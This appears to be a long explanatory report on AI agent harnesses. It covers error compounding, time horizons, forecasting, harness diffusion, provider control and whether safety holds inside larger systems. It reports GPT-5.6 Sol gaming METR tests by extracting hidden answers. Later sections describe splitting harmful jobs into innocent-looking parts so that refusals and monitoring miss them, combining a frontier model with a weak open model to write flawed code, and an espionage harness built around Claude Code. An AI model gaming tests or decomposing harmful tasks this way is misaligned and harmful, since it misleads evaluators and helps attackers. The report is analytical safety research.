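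To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones they had written. When all of those answers were correct, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so length alone wasn't the problem for them. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history grew. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and they tentatively suggest that a model trained to produce a likely continuation will continue a record full of errors with more errors.

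Larger models still showed the effect, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't. Of the changes a harness could make, hiding older turns helped, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on them. Asking the models to verify their earlier totals had mixed results, because the checking used up context and introduced new arithmetic mistakes. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly.

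Self-conditioning matters only when the agent can recover from a mistake, because otherwise the first mistake has already failed the run. A wrong edit to the invoice program can usually be reversed, but an agent with several wrong edits in its history may be more likely to make another. A harness that repaired those edits and removed them from the prompt would also prevent some later errors, so its effect could be larger than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues searched published records of failed runs for mistakes that seemed to result from earlier ones. They found such mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, though they warn that these judgements are subjective.

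They also measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in a single turn and still get the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If each model were equally likely to make a mistake on every addition, their error rates would be about one in 9,800, 1,900 and 540, respectively. On a test of single additions, they would score 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%, a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though GPT-5 can work through a list 18 times as long.

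Steps in real tasks are rarely equally hard. If 99 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds half the time, the whole task succeeds 45% of the time. Making the 99 easy steps perfect raises the task's success rate only to 50%, but raising the hard step's success rate to 90% brings the task's to 82%. The question about *Blow Out* was an extreme case, since the old harness never completed one necessary step and the new harness nearly always did.

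Tasks of similar length also differ in difficulty. If all two-hour tasks consisted of similar steps, an agent with a two-hour horizon would get the same result in all six runs on only about 3% of them. GPT-5, however, got the same result in all its runs on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. The formula therefore predicts results on individual tasks poorly, although it could still describe the average over many tasks.

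### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used METR's data to test whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, measuring task length in minutes of human work instead of steps. If the risk is constant, the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is a half-life. An agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough to the prediction, given the noise.

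Humans didn't fit the pattern. They succeeded on about 50% of 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a half-life of 90 minutes would predict 0.4%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve mixes people of different ability.

Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on:

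$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and λ sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for humans and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. Ord was persuaded by this result and gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

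The change matters most for very short and very long tasks. With a two-hour 50% horizon and a constant failure rate, an agent completes 99% of tasks that take a human about 1 minute 44 seconds, and 0.4% of 16-hour tasks. With κ at 0.6, it reaches 99% only on tasks of about six seconds but completes 9% of the 16-hour tasks. The available data aren't enough to establish these figures. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits about as well as the Weibull, but Ord notes that the 99% horizons from the two curves differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

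If the failure rate really fell during a task, small improvements would lengthen the horizon even more than the simple formula implies. Halving the rate at every point in the task would multiply the horizon by 2^(1/κ), which is about 3.2 when κ is 0.6.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve can't establish this. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half eight hours. As task length increases from zero to one hour, the agent's average success rate drops by 29%. Between eight and 16 hours, it drops by only about 8% per extra hour, because almost all the long tasks the agent completes are the easier kind. The failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

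Repeated runs can help separate the explanations. Requiring two independent runs to both succeed is equivalent to doubling the failure rate, so the drop in success shows how sensitive the horizon is to that rate. In Zhao's model, halving the rate multiplies the horizon by 2 to the power 1/k, where k plays the role of κ within a single task. His median estimate of 1/k across 20 models is 0.66, or 0.98 on tasks whose human times METR only estimated, so halving the rate would multiply the horizon by about 1.6 to 2. None of his main analyses found a model whose failure rate clearly falls during a task, which removes the main reason to expect more than a doubling. The estimates depend on assumptions he can't verify, such as that a task's difficulty per minute is unrelated to its length. The paper is also a preprint by a single author who relied heavily on AI assistants for the mathematics and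 code.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about sudden jumps in language models before agents became common. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, then did much better. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's architecture was the cause. The much larger PaLM later beat chance without the kind of redesign they had suggested.

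Wei and colleagues also counted techniques as emergent. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, did better than ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jumps looked sudden because of the metric researchers had chosen. The usual score counts a sum as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit of a four-digit answer right half the time gets 6% of the answers right. At 80% per digit it gets 41% right, and at 95% it gets 81% right. The same calculation applies to an agent's steps. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three used metrics that give credit for getting closer to the right digits, performance improved gradually as models grew.

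Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They noted that exact matching can hide gradual progress, and found that on six tasks, models assigned more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They considered the explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right. They also couldn't predict from the probabilities when the scores would rise. The dispute remains open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as contested, while the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still emphasizes abrupt improvements on particular tasks.

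Scoring the same outputs again with partial credit can separate the two cases. If the partial score rises smoothly, the jump comes from the requirement that everything be right, but if it also jumps, the ability itself changed quickly. For an agent, the partial score could be the share of steps it gets right, or how far it gets before its first serious mistake. Final scores alone don't show how much each turn improved, even when the gap is as large as the one between the two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3.

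### When all or nothing is the right score

Even when a jump comes from the metric, the practical results can also change suddenly. Partial credit is useful for studying how a model improves, but people who need a finished job judge it as all or nothing, however a benchmark scores it. For example, a bank transfer doesn't reach the right account if one digit of the account number is wrong.

Suppose a firm gains $50 from each 100-step job that its agent completes, spends $50 cleaning up after each failure, and pays $10 per run. If the agent is 99% accurate per step, the firm loses about $23 per job. With the checker that repairs 80% of errors, it makes about $22 per job. The firm breaks even at a success rate of 60%, or 99.5% per step, so raising accuracy by less than one percentage point per step takes it from never using the agent to using it for every job. If many firms have similar costs,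 they may all switch at about the same time. The same arithmetic applies to a harmful task that does serious damage only if every stage works.

### Forecasting scores two ways

If jumps come from smooth progress in step accuracy, evaluators could in principle forecast them by tracking that accuracy, but the formula also magnifies measurement errors. If an evaluator counts ten mistakes in 1,000 steps, the agent's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Its success rate on a 100-step task could therefore be anywhere from 61% down to 16%.

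In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried a less direct method. They started with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people choose the better of two models' answers. They fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time, and then an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. This let them use a steady trend in ratings to predict a score that rises unevenly. When they tested the method on past results from 38 models, mostly on question-answering benchmarks, its typical error for the best models was about 10 percentage points.

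For agents, the harness was a larger source of uncertainty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high. They expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026 and agents in a simple harness to reach it in January 2028, so on this forecast a good harness brings that score forward by almost two years. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the two forecasts were closer, at 55% and 66%, which they thought was probably because people had put far less effort into elicitation there.

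The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified was much too low. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 76.8% in mini-swe-agent, which is a simple harness like the one Pimpale and colleagues used, though not identical. They had warned that their method left out the recent gains from letting models reason for longer and might be too conservative. The gap between harnesses also shrank. They forecast a difference of 33 points, but later comparisons on coding tasks that kept the model fixed suggest at most about ten. A builder who relied on the low forecast would have seen the new models as a jump. The high forecast was probably closer, but it was extrapolated from the best past harnesses, and they acknowledge that a later breakthrough in harness design could make it too low as well.

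### One model, three horizons

A forecast also needs a reliable starting measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how it scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in its ReAct harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

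| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

At the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. At the highest, 270 hours, it would be an enormous jump. The two figures are more than four doublings apart, which is over two years of progress if horizons double every six months.

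Each way of scoring has a flaw. A model that finds the hidden answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its skill at the intended task. Counting it as a failure may understate that skill, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also believes the wording of the task and the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats. A builder could therefore change the measured horizon by rewriting a prompt, even if the model became no better at the work.

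METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. This method is reasonable for a model that continues a steady series, but an evaluator who uses the trend to choose between 11 hours and 270 hours would probably miss a real departure from that trend.

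## Who can obtain the gains

Other people can match a more capable agent only if they can get both its harness and a suitable model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) studies a similar question about the falling cost of training models. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The paper distinguishes the access effect of such a fall, which is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance, from the performance effect, which is that people who spend as much as before get a better model.

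A capability can spread widely while the largest investors stay ahead. Suppose a useful skill appears only in models above a certain level of performance. As costs fall, the largest investors reach that level first, then mid-sized companies, and eventually individuals. By then, the largest investors have much better models.

The same reasoning applies to harnesses. If a free harness adds ten points to every model's score, a firm's agent that scored 50 now reaches the leader's old score of 60, but the leader's agent now scores 70, so the gap is unchanged. The gap narrows if the harness helps weak models more and widens if it helps strong ones more.

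A benchmark's performance ceiling also narrows the gap between the leading models and the rest, because the leaders can't score much higher. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, nearly matched Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified but scored far below it on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.

Harness improvements may not reach the largest investors first. Pilz and colleagues expect these investors to discover most dangerous capabilities before others do, which gives developers and governments some time to prepare. But Poetiq and Johan Land overtook every available model on ARC-AGI-2 by building harnesses around models they hadn't trained. If an outsider finds a new capability before the model's developer does, developers and governments may have no time to prepare.

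### Copying a harness

Many harnesses are free, and anyone can read the code of mini-swe-agent or the command-line version of Codex. Even secret harnesses can leak, as Claude Code's did by accident in March 2026, according to Gundlach and colleagues. They think harnesses may need as much protection as model weights, depending on how closely a harness fits one model. A thief would need both the weights and a closely fitted harness to get the full performance, but a leaked harness that works well with any model could improve many models at once.

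Claude Code seems to work reasonably well with at least one unrelated model. *Polar* (2026) describes a system for training models through unmodified harnesses. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B scored 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, 34.6% in Qwen Code, the harness made for Qwen models, and only 3.8% in Codex. The experiment didn't modify Claude Code, so people evidently don't need its source code to run it with another model. The leak probably mattered more to people who wanted to study or modify the design.

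A fitted harness can also help someone who has only a home computer. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a free harness of the same name for small models, and reports that a model with about 2 billion parameters scored 0.821 in it and 0.271 in the best of three rival harnesses. In 53 of the 54 runs with the rivals, the agent stopped within two minutes, although it had at least 90 minutes. Wang and Huang think small models lack procedural knowledge, such as knowing to check that a file exists before reporting that the job is done. When they switched off five of Mingbird's six completion checks, the average score fell by 0.152 on 18 tasks that they had not used to design the harness. Their other study had found no clear effect from switching off a final check.

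Wang and Huang also wrote the main benchmark, which mostly tests whether an agent can finish a modest job and produce a usable file. But Mingbird came first or tied for first in all three parts of an outside benchmark with simulated users. At the bottom of the market, the access effect gives people with ordinary computers agents that can finish simple jobs but are not close to frontier agents.

### Harnesses written by models

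Fitting a harness to a model used to require a skilled engineer, but models can now do much of this work. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, a folder with the code, scores and run records of every harness tried so far. In each round, the agent looked for the causes of failures and wrote new harnesses. A typical search tested about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. In a text-classification experiment, the best harness scored 56.7% when the agent could read the run records and 41.3% when it saw only code and scores. Lee and colleagues think this kind of search became practical only around early 2026, after coding agents improved considerably.

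One harness found by automated search raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models that hadn't been part of the search. This modest gain is good evidence that people can copy an automatically designed harness from one model to another.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) compared how well nine models could improve a harness for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model started from a simple loop with a shell and a tool for submitting answers, and could test revisions on 160 tasks for up to 20 rounds. The researchers then scored its final version on 448 other tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the overall score the most, by 16.6 points, from 29.7 to 46.3. A combination of human-built harnesses, one for each kind of task, scored 47.5. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, raised the score by 9.7 points, so builders can use this method without access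 to a closed model.

The 16.6-point gain probably overstates what a builder would get on ordinary tasks. Huang and colleagues selected tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher in earlier tests. Two of the five benchmarks in the overall score involve search, and they account for about 13 of the 16.6 points. The original harness had no dedicated search tool, so Sol wrote one, along with a program that removes clutter from web pages. On office tasks, its harness gained only 3.2 points. Each search for a better harness ran only once, so part of the difference between models may be luck.

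Huang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with other models doing the tasks. The table shows overall scores. Each improved score appears to come from a separate search, so these results don't show that one finished harness would help all three models.

| Model doing the tasks | Starting harness | Harness written by Qwen3.7-Max | Harness written by GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | 27.9 | 29.2 |
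| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 48.4 |

Both effects that Pilz and colleagues describe appear here. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in either new harness beat GLM-5.2 in the starting harness, so a builder with the weaker model could reach the stronger model's old level. GLM-5.2 also improved and stayed ahead when both models had new harnesses. The weakest model gained the most, which narrowed its gap with the strongest from 24 points to 15 or 19, depending on which model wrote the harnesses.

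### The case for concentration

Gundlach and colleagues think harnesses are more likely to concentrate the AI industry than to spread its capabilities. This is because they expect that harnesses will help expensive models more than cheap ones, that designing a good harness will take more and more computation, and that developers will gain from improving a model and its harness together. They acknowledge that their view is speculative and that cheap models in good harnesses could instead weaken the position of expensive ones.

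The Evo-Bench table is evidence against the expectation that expensive models gain most, and so is *AI4AI at Test-Time*. The best harness in that study raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91 on four sets of questions about other people's beliefs and goals. Harnesses helped GPT-5.4-mini more than they helped the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash, though a stronger model has less room to improve on such questions.

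On longer tasks, the evidence suggests the opposite. When Hu and colleagues asked agents to rebuild whole programs, only the newest models consistently did better in a richer harness. Weak models seem to gain most when the harness supplies a missing tool or a simple procedure, and strong models when the job is too long and complicated for weaker ones to make use of the extra machinery.

Harness design is still cheap. In Evo-Bench, the model calls for Sol's search cost over $500, while GLM-5.2 gained 13.8 points for under $40 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 9.4 for less than $1. These figures exclude the cost of running the test tasks. Larger budgets produced better harnesses for both models that Huang and colleagues tested this way, which gives Gundlach and colleagues some support. But Sol's search cost more than 12 times as much as GLM-5.2's and gained only 2.8 points more. Few companies would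 find $500 an obstacle. The cost of using an elaborate harness could matter more, since Land's ARC-AGI-2 system cost $39 per puzzle.

Training is the advantage that outsiders would find hardest to overcome. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code, adjust Claude Code to suit the new model, and train again. An outside builder can adjust a harness but can't change Claude's weights. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that a developer could favour particular products by training its models to work best with them, much as Apple can favour its own apps in its App Store. An outside harness might then get worse results after a model upgrade. Gundlach and colleagues' data can't show whether Anthropic already benefits from training Claude with Claude Code. OpenAI doesn't publish its recipe for training Codex either, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration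 Traces* (2026) notes, so outsiders have to look for evidence in smaller models.

### Does training tie a model to one harness?

*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that it partly does. The researchers divided a harness into five parts: the system prompt, tools, feedback from the environment, context management and workflow. Three versions of each part give 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. They trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in a single harness and another across 18 harnesses, chosen so that every pair of versions from two different parts occurred equally often. They then tested both copies on general computer tasks.

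| Harness used in the test | Before training | Trained in one harness | Trained in 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | – | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| 18 unseen combinations, average | 34.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% |
| Claude Code | 37.6% | 46.0% | 49.6% |

The model trained in one harness lost almost 12 points in the unseen combinations and almost 14 in Claude Code. The loss in Claude Code is probably a result of the training rather than a weakness of the harness, because the untrained version did slightly better there than in the unseen combinations. Even so, the trained model beat the untrained one by 8 points in Claude Code and 13 in the unseen combinations, so much of what it had learned was useful elsewhere.

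Training across 18 harnesses removed nearly all of the loss in the unseen combinations and lowered performance in the original harness by only 0.2 points. Developers therefore have some control over how closely a model depends on one harness. A company can vary the harness during training to make its model work in other people's products, but it has less reason to do so if it wants to protect its own product.

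Varied training doesn't always make a model portable. The copy trained in 18 harnesses still scored 10 points lower in Claude Code than in the original harness. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on records from four coding harnesses and found no significant gain in a fifth. The share of bugs fixed differed by about 7 points among the four, but training raised it by less than one point on average. The model fixed fewer than one bug in ten in each of these harnesses, so it may have been too weak to learn much. Le and colleagues note that Kimi K3's developer also varied the harness during training, yet Kimi K3's results still depended heavily on the harness in the tests by Li and colleagues.

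Retraining can also fit a model to someone else's harness. *Polar* trained Qwen3.5-4B through Codex and raised the model's score in that harness from 3.8% to 26.4%. In Qwen Code, where the model already did well, training added only 0.6 points. Researchers have also published ways to improve models and harnesses together. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a method that changes a coding agent's tools during the model's training. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model, trained to edit its own harness, did about as well as Meta-Harness on one text-classification task without help from a frontier model. Joint training is therefore not limited to the largest companies, although doing it with a frontier model requires that model's weights.

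Li and colleagues found that developers' own harnesses were not reliably the best for their models. On the two benchmarks where Claude Code was the best harness for Opus 5, it led by only 1.1 and 3.5 points. Training a model through a harness clearly affects which harness suits the model, but it hasn't yet given developers an advantage that outside builders can't match.

### What an API provider controls

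Pilz and colleagues point out that an API gives people access to models they could never afford to train, while the developer keeps control over how those models are used. The developer can charge for access, add safeguards and decide whether customers may train the model further. It can also set tiers of access, for example by giving everyone a model that refuses certain requests and giving only vetted organizations a less restricted version.

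Providers can set access tiers for features as well as models. GPT-6 Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 depended partly on preserving its hidden reasoning between requests. Customers can't reproduce this feature, because the provider doesn't show them the reasoning. OpenAI offers the feature to API developers, but a provider could keep such features for its own products. Outside builders would then be at a disadvantage even if they copied the rest of the harness.

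The provider can also monitor use. An agent such as Codex resends the conversation with each request, so the provider receives the task, the tool results and the model's earlier replies. It can check these for signs of misuse and refuse to continue. It sees much less if a harness splits a job among several providers or runs tools without sending their results to the model.

Finally, the provider can close an account or retire a model. The harm to the builder depends on what alternatives are available and how well they suit the harness. Replacing Astra with Opus 5 in PI would have halved the number of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 4. The provider has the most power over its customers when no other available model can do the tasks they need.

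### When the weights are public

This control ends when a developer releases the weights. People can then run the model on their own computers or through any company willing to host it, and the developer sees none of their requests. Nor can the developer add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. Pilz and colleagues describe the spread as irreversible. Hosting companies can still monitor their own customers, and large models need expensive hardware, but the original developer controls neither of these limits.

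Public weights also weaken the advantage of training a model and harness together, because a builder can retrain the model for a different harness, as the Codex result in *Polar* shows. The remaining advantage of closed models is their quality, which varies by task. With each model in its best harness, the open-weight GLM-5.3 solved three-quarters as many tasks on Terminal-Bench 4 as Opus 5. For work that an open-weight model can do, losing access to a closed model may be only an inconvenience.

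An open-weight model can also become more useful after its release without any change to its weights. In Wang and Huang's tests, changing the harness tripled the score of a small model that can run on a laptop. If someone writes a harness that gives an open-weight model a dangerous ability, the model's developer can't recall the copies people already have, even if it withholds its next model.

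## Whether a safe model stays safe inside a larger system

Developers decide how to release a model, and with which safeguards, largely from tests of that model. Suppose a model passes because it refuses harmful requests, answers truthfully and doesn't flatter the user. A builder then gives it tools, a memory and other agents to work with. The weights are the same, but the test results may no longer describe how the system behaves, for several reasons:

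- The model may refuse less often. Earlier research cited by Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found leading models unexpectedly willing to do openly malicious tasks when they worked as agents.
- A harness can split a harmful job into requests that each look harmless, so the model never sees anything to refuse.
- Mistakes can do more damage. A chatbot that miscounts the days in a refund period gives bad advice, while an agent with access to the accounts pays out the money.
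- Agents can pass goals, errors and discoveries to one another, which a test of a single agent can't reveal.

A system can also become more dangerous while the model's refusal rate stays the same. Suppose a model refuses 95 of every 100 harmful requests and succeeds at one of the five it accepts. If a better harness lets it succeed at four of the five, the system completes four times as many harmful tasks with the same refusal rate. The gain of 14 to 28 points that Starace measured for Claude Opus 4.7 could therefore matter for safety even if refusal tests showed no change.

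### Small average effects in six models

Gringras measured how much the harness changes scores on safety benchmarks. He collected 62,808 responses from six models and analysed 60,112, excluding the rest for reasons such as empty answers or a provider supplying the wrong model. The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses), and whether the model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones.

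Each model answered questions directly and in three harnesses. The first was a ReAct loop with a few simple tools. The second added a critic, a second call to the same model to review the answer. The third, called map-reduce, split the question into parts, answered each in a separate call that did not include the full question, and combined the results in a final call. The table shows the share of safe answers with a direct call and the change in percentage points in each harness.

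| Model | Direct call | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

On average, ReAct and the critic each lowered the score by only 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, but much of that loss may come from missing answer options. Most of the benchmarks are multiple choice, and the map-reduce harness usually dropped the options when it split up a question. When Gringras restored them on 200 questions, four of the five models he tested recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, while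 Llama 4 recovered none. The restored version also changed the prompts in other ways, so these figures don't show exactly how much of the loss the missing options caused.

A separate experiment compared direct calls with a harness while keeping the question format constant. Five models answered 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, both directly and through a harness that gave the full question to three calls and combined their answers. On multiple-choice questions, the direct calls and the harness both got 772 of 1,100 right. On open-ended questions, the direct calls got 843 right and the harness got 837. Changing the format made a much larger difference. For example, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 34% in multiple-choice form to 53% in open-ended form. Part of that gap could come from the scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a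 language model judged the open-ended ones.

This is good evidence that, on average, a harness doesn't change a model's answers much if it passes the model the whole question. It is weaker evidence about agents that act, because bad answers had no effect on the outside world and only about a quarter of the ReAct runs used a tool.

### A bank assistant in five harnesses

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, scored actions instead of answers. He built a simulated bank whose agents could process loan withdrawals, refund fees, transfer money and block cards. A manual of conduct rules, mostly adapted from European law, told them when each action was allowed. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases in five harnesses:

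- a pipeline in which the bank's software looks everything up in advance and the model returns a list of actions;
- a tool loop with the full manual in the prompt;
- the same loop, but with the manual available only through a search tool;
- the loop with a long, harmless customer history added;
- the loop with a reviewer, another call to the same model that can block an action or message.

A case counted as correct if the agent did nothing forbidden and everything required.

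| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Manual by search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Of the four models, the Qwen model was the most compliant with a reviewer and the least compliant when it had to search for the rules. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the harness made no detectable difference. If a bank tested the Qwen model with the manual in the prompt and then moved the manual behind a search tool, the assistant would be noticeably less compliant, even with the same weights.

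The claim that the effect depends on the model is still tentative. Huyut's direct test gave p = 0.07, which misses the usual threshold for significance. The gap between Qwen's best and worst harness was 18 cases, and the 156 cases are variations on only 39 situations, so they provide less information than 156 independent cases would.

### How both results can be right

Averages hide effects that go in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, but the average change across models was only +0.4. Huyut found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Averaged over models, his harnesses ranged from 87.3% to 92.1%, less than half the range for Qwen alone. He considers his results consistent with those of Gringras, and both concluded that developers need to test each configuration.

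The choice of statistic also makes the effects in Gringras's study look smaller. The type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Yet in the same data, map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 answers. The harness's share of the variation can be small because most answers are the same in every harness. A similar calculation from the Qwen scores puts that share at about 1.6%, although Qwen failed 28 cases in its worst harness and 10 in its best. For deciding whether a system is safe enough, the number of failures is more useful than the share of variation.

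The largest losses in both studies occurred when the harness left out information. In map-reduce this was usually the answer options, and in the bank it was the rules. Agents broke a rule in 17.1% of cases when the search tool failed to find a relevant section of the manual, compared with 10.3% when it found one. The very large capability differences on coding benchmarks had a similar cause. But missing information can't explain everything, since violations also rose slightly, from 9.6% to 11.1%, with the long customer history, when the manual was still in the prompt.

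Results from other studies are similarly mixed. Huyut cites SABER, a benchmark of coding agents in which rates of harmful violations were nearly identical across three harnesses, and another study in which the same model behaved differently in its developer's harness and a shared one. None of these results shows how a harness affects rarer and more serious behaviour. Gringras didn't test for scheming or for help with weapons, and he notes that the results of those tests might depend on the format too.

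### Two models that share a harmful job

A builder can also combine models from different developers, none of whom may have tested the combination. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied this with the models of that time in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They argue that some harmful tasks consist of a difficult part that is innocent on its own and an easy part that is plainly harmful. The difficult part is innocent, so a frontier model will do it, and a weaker open-weight model that refuses less can do the easy part.

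One experiment tested whether models could produce working programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in none of 300 examples, because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B usually tried but succeeded in only 2%, or 3.3% when it did the innocent and harmful parts of the task separately. When Claude did the innocent part and Llama the harmful one, they succeeded in 43%. Splitting the task had barely helped Llama alone, so most of the gain came from combining different models. For tasks that people find hard to split, Jones and colleagues had the weak model propose related innocent problems, had the frontier model solve them, and gave the solutions to the weak model as examples.

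Claude counted as safe because it refused to write programs that it was able to write, and Llama because it lacked the skill, though it was willing. Some of the other weak models could already do harm alone. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24% of examples by itself and 50% with Claude 3 Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%. GPT-4 judged the programs, rather than security experts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a difference as large as 3% against 43% would probably remain with better grading.

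Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow as both the weak and the strong models improve. Their data support this better for the weak model than for the strong one. Replacing the smallest Claude 3 model with the largest raised Llama 2 70B's success rate only from 39% to 43%, which is within the margin of error. Open-weight models have improved greatly since 2024, which makes them better partners, but attackers also need a closed model for fewer tasks.

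Stricter refusals are a poor defence against this method, because the frontier model receives an ordinary programming request, and refusing it would mean refusing honest programmers as well. Monitoring also helps less, because the provider never sees the harmful half of the work. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test combinations for as long as a model is on the market, since any new release could complete a harmful combination. With 50 models there are 1,225 possible pairs, before counting different harnesses.

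### A harness built for espionage

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had built its own harness around Claude Code, with tools connected through MCP. The harness split each attack into small technical jobs for subagents, and each job looked legitimate on its own. It also tracked progress, moved the operation from one stage to the next and combined the results.

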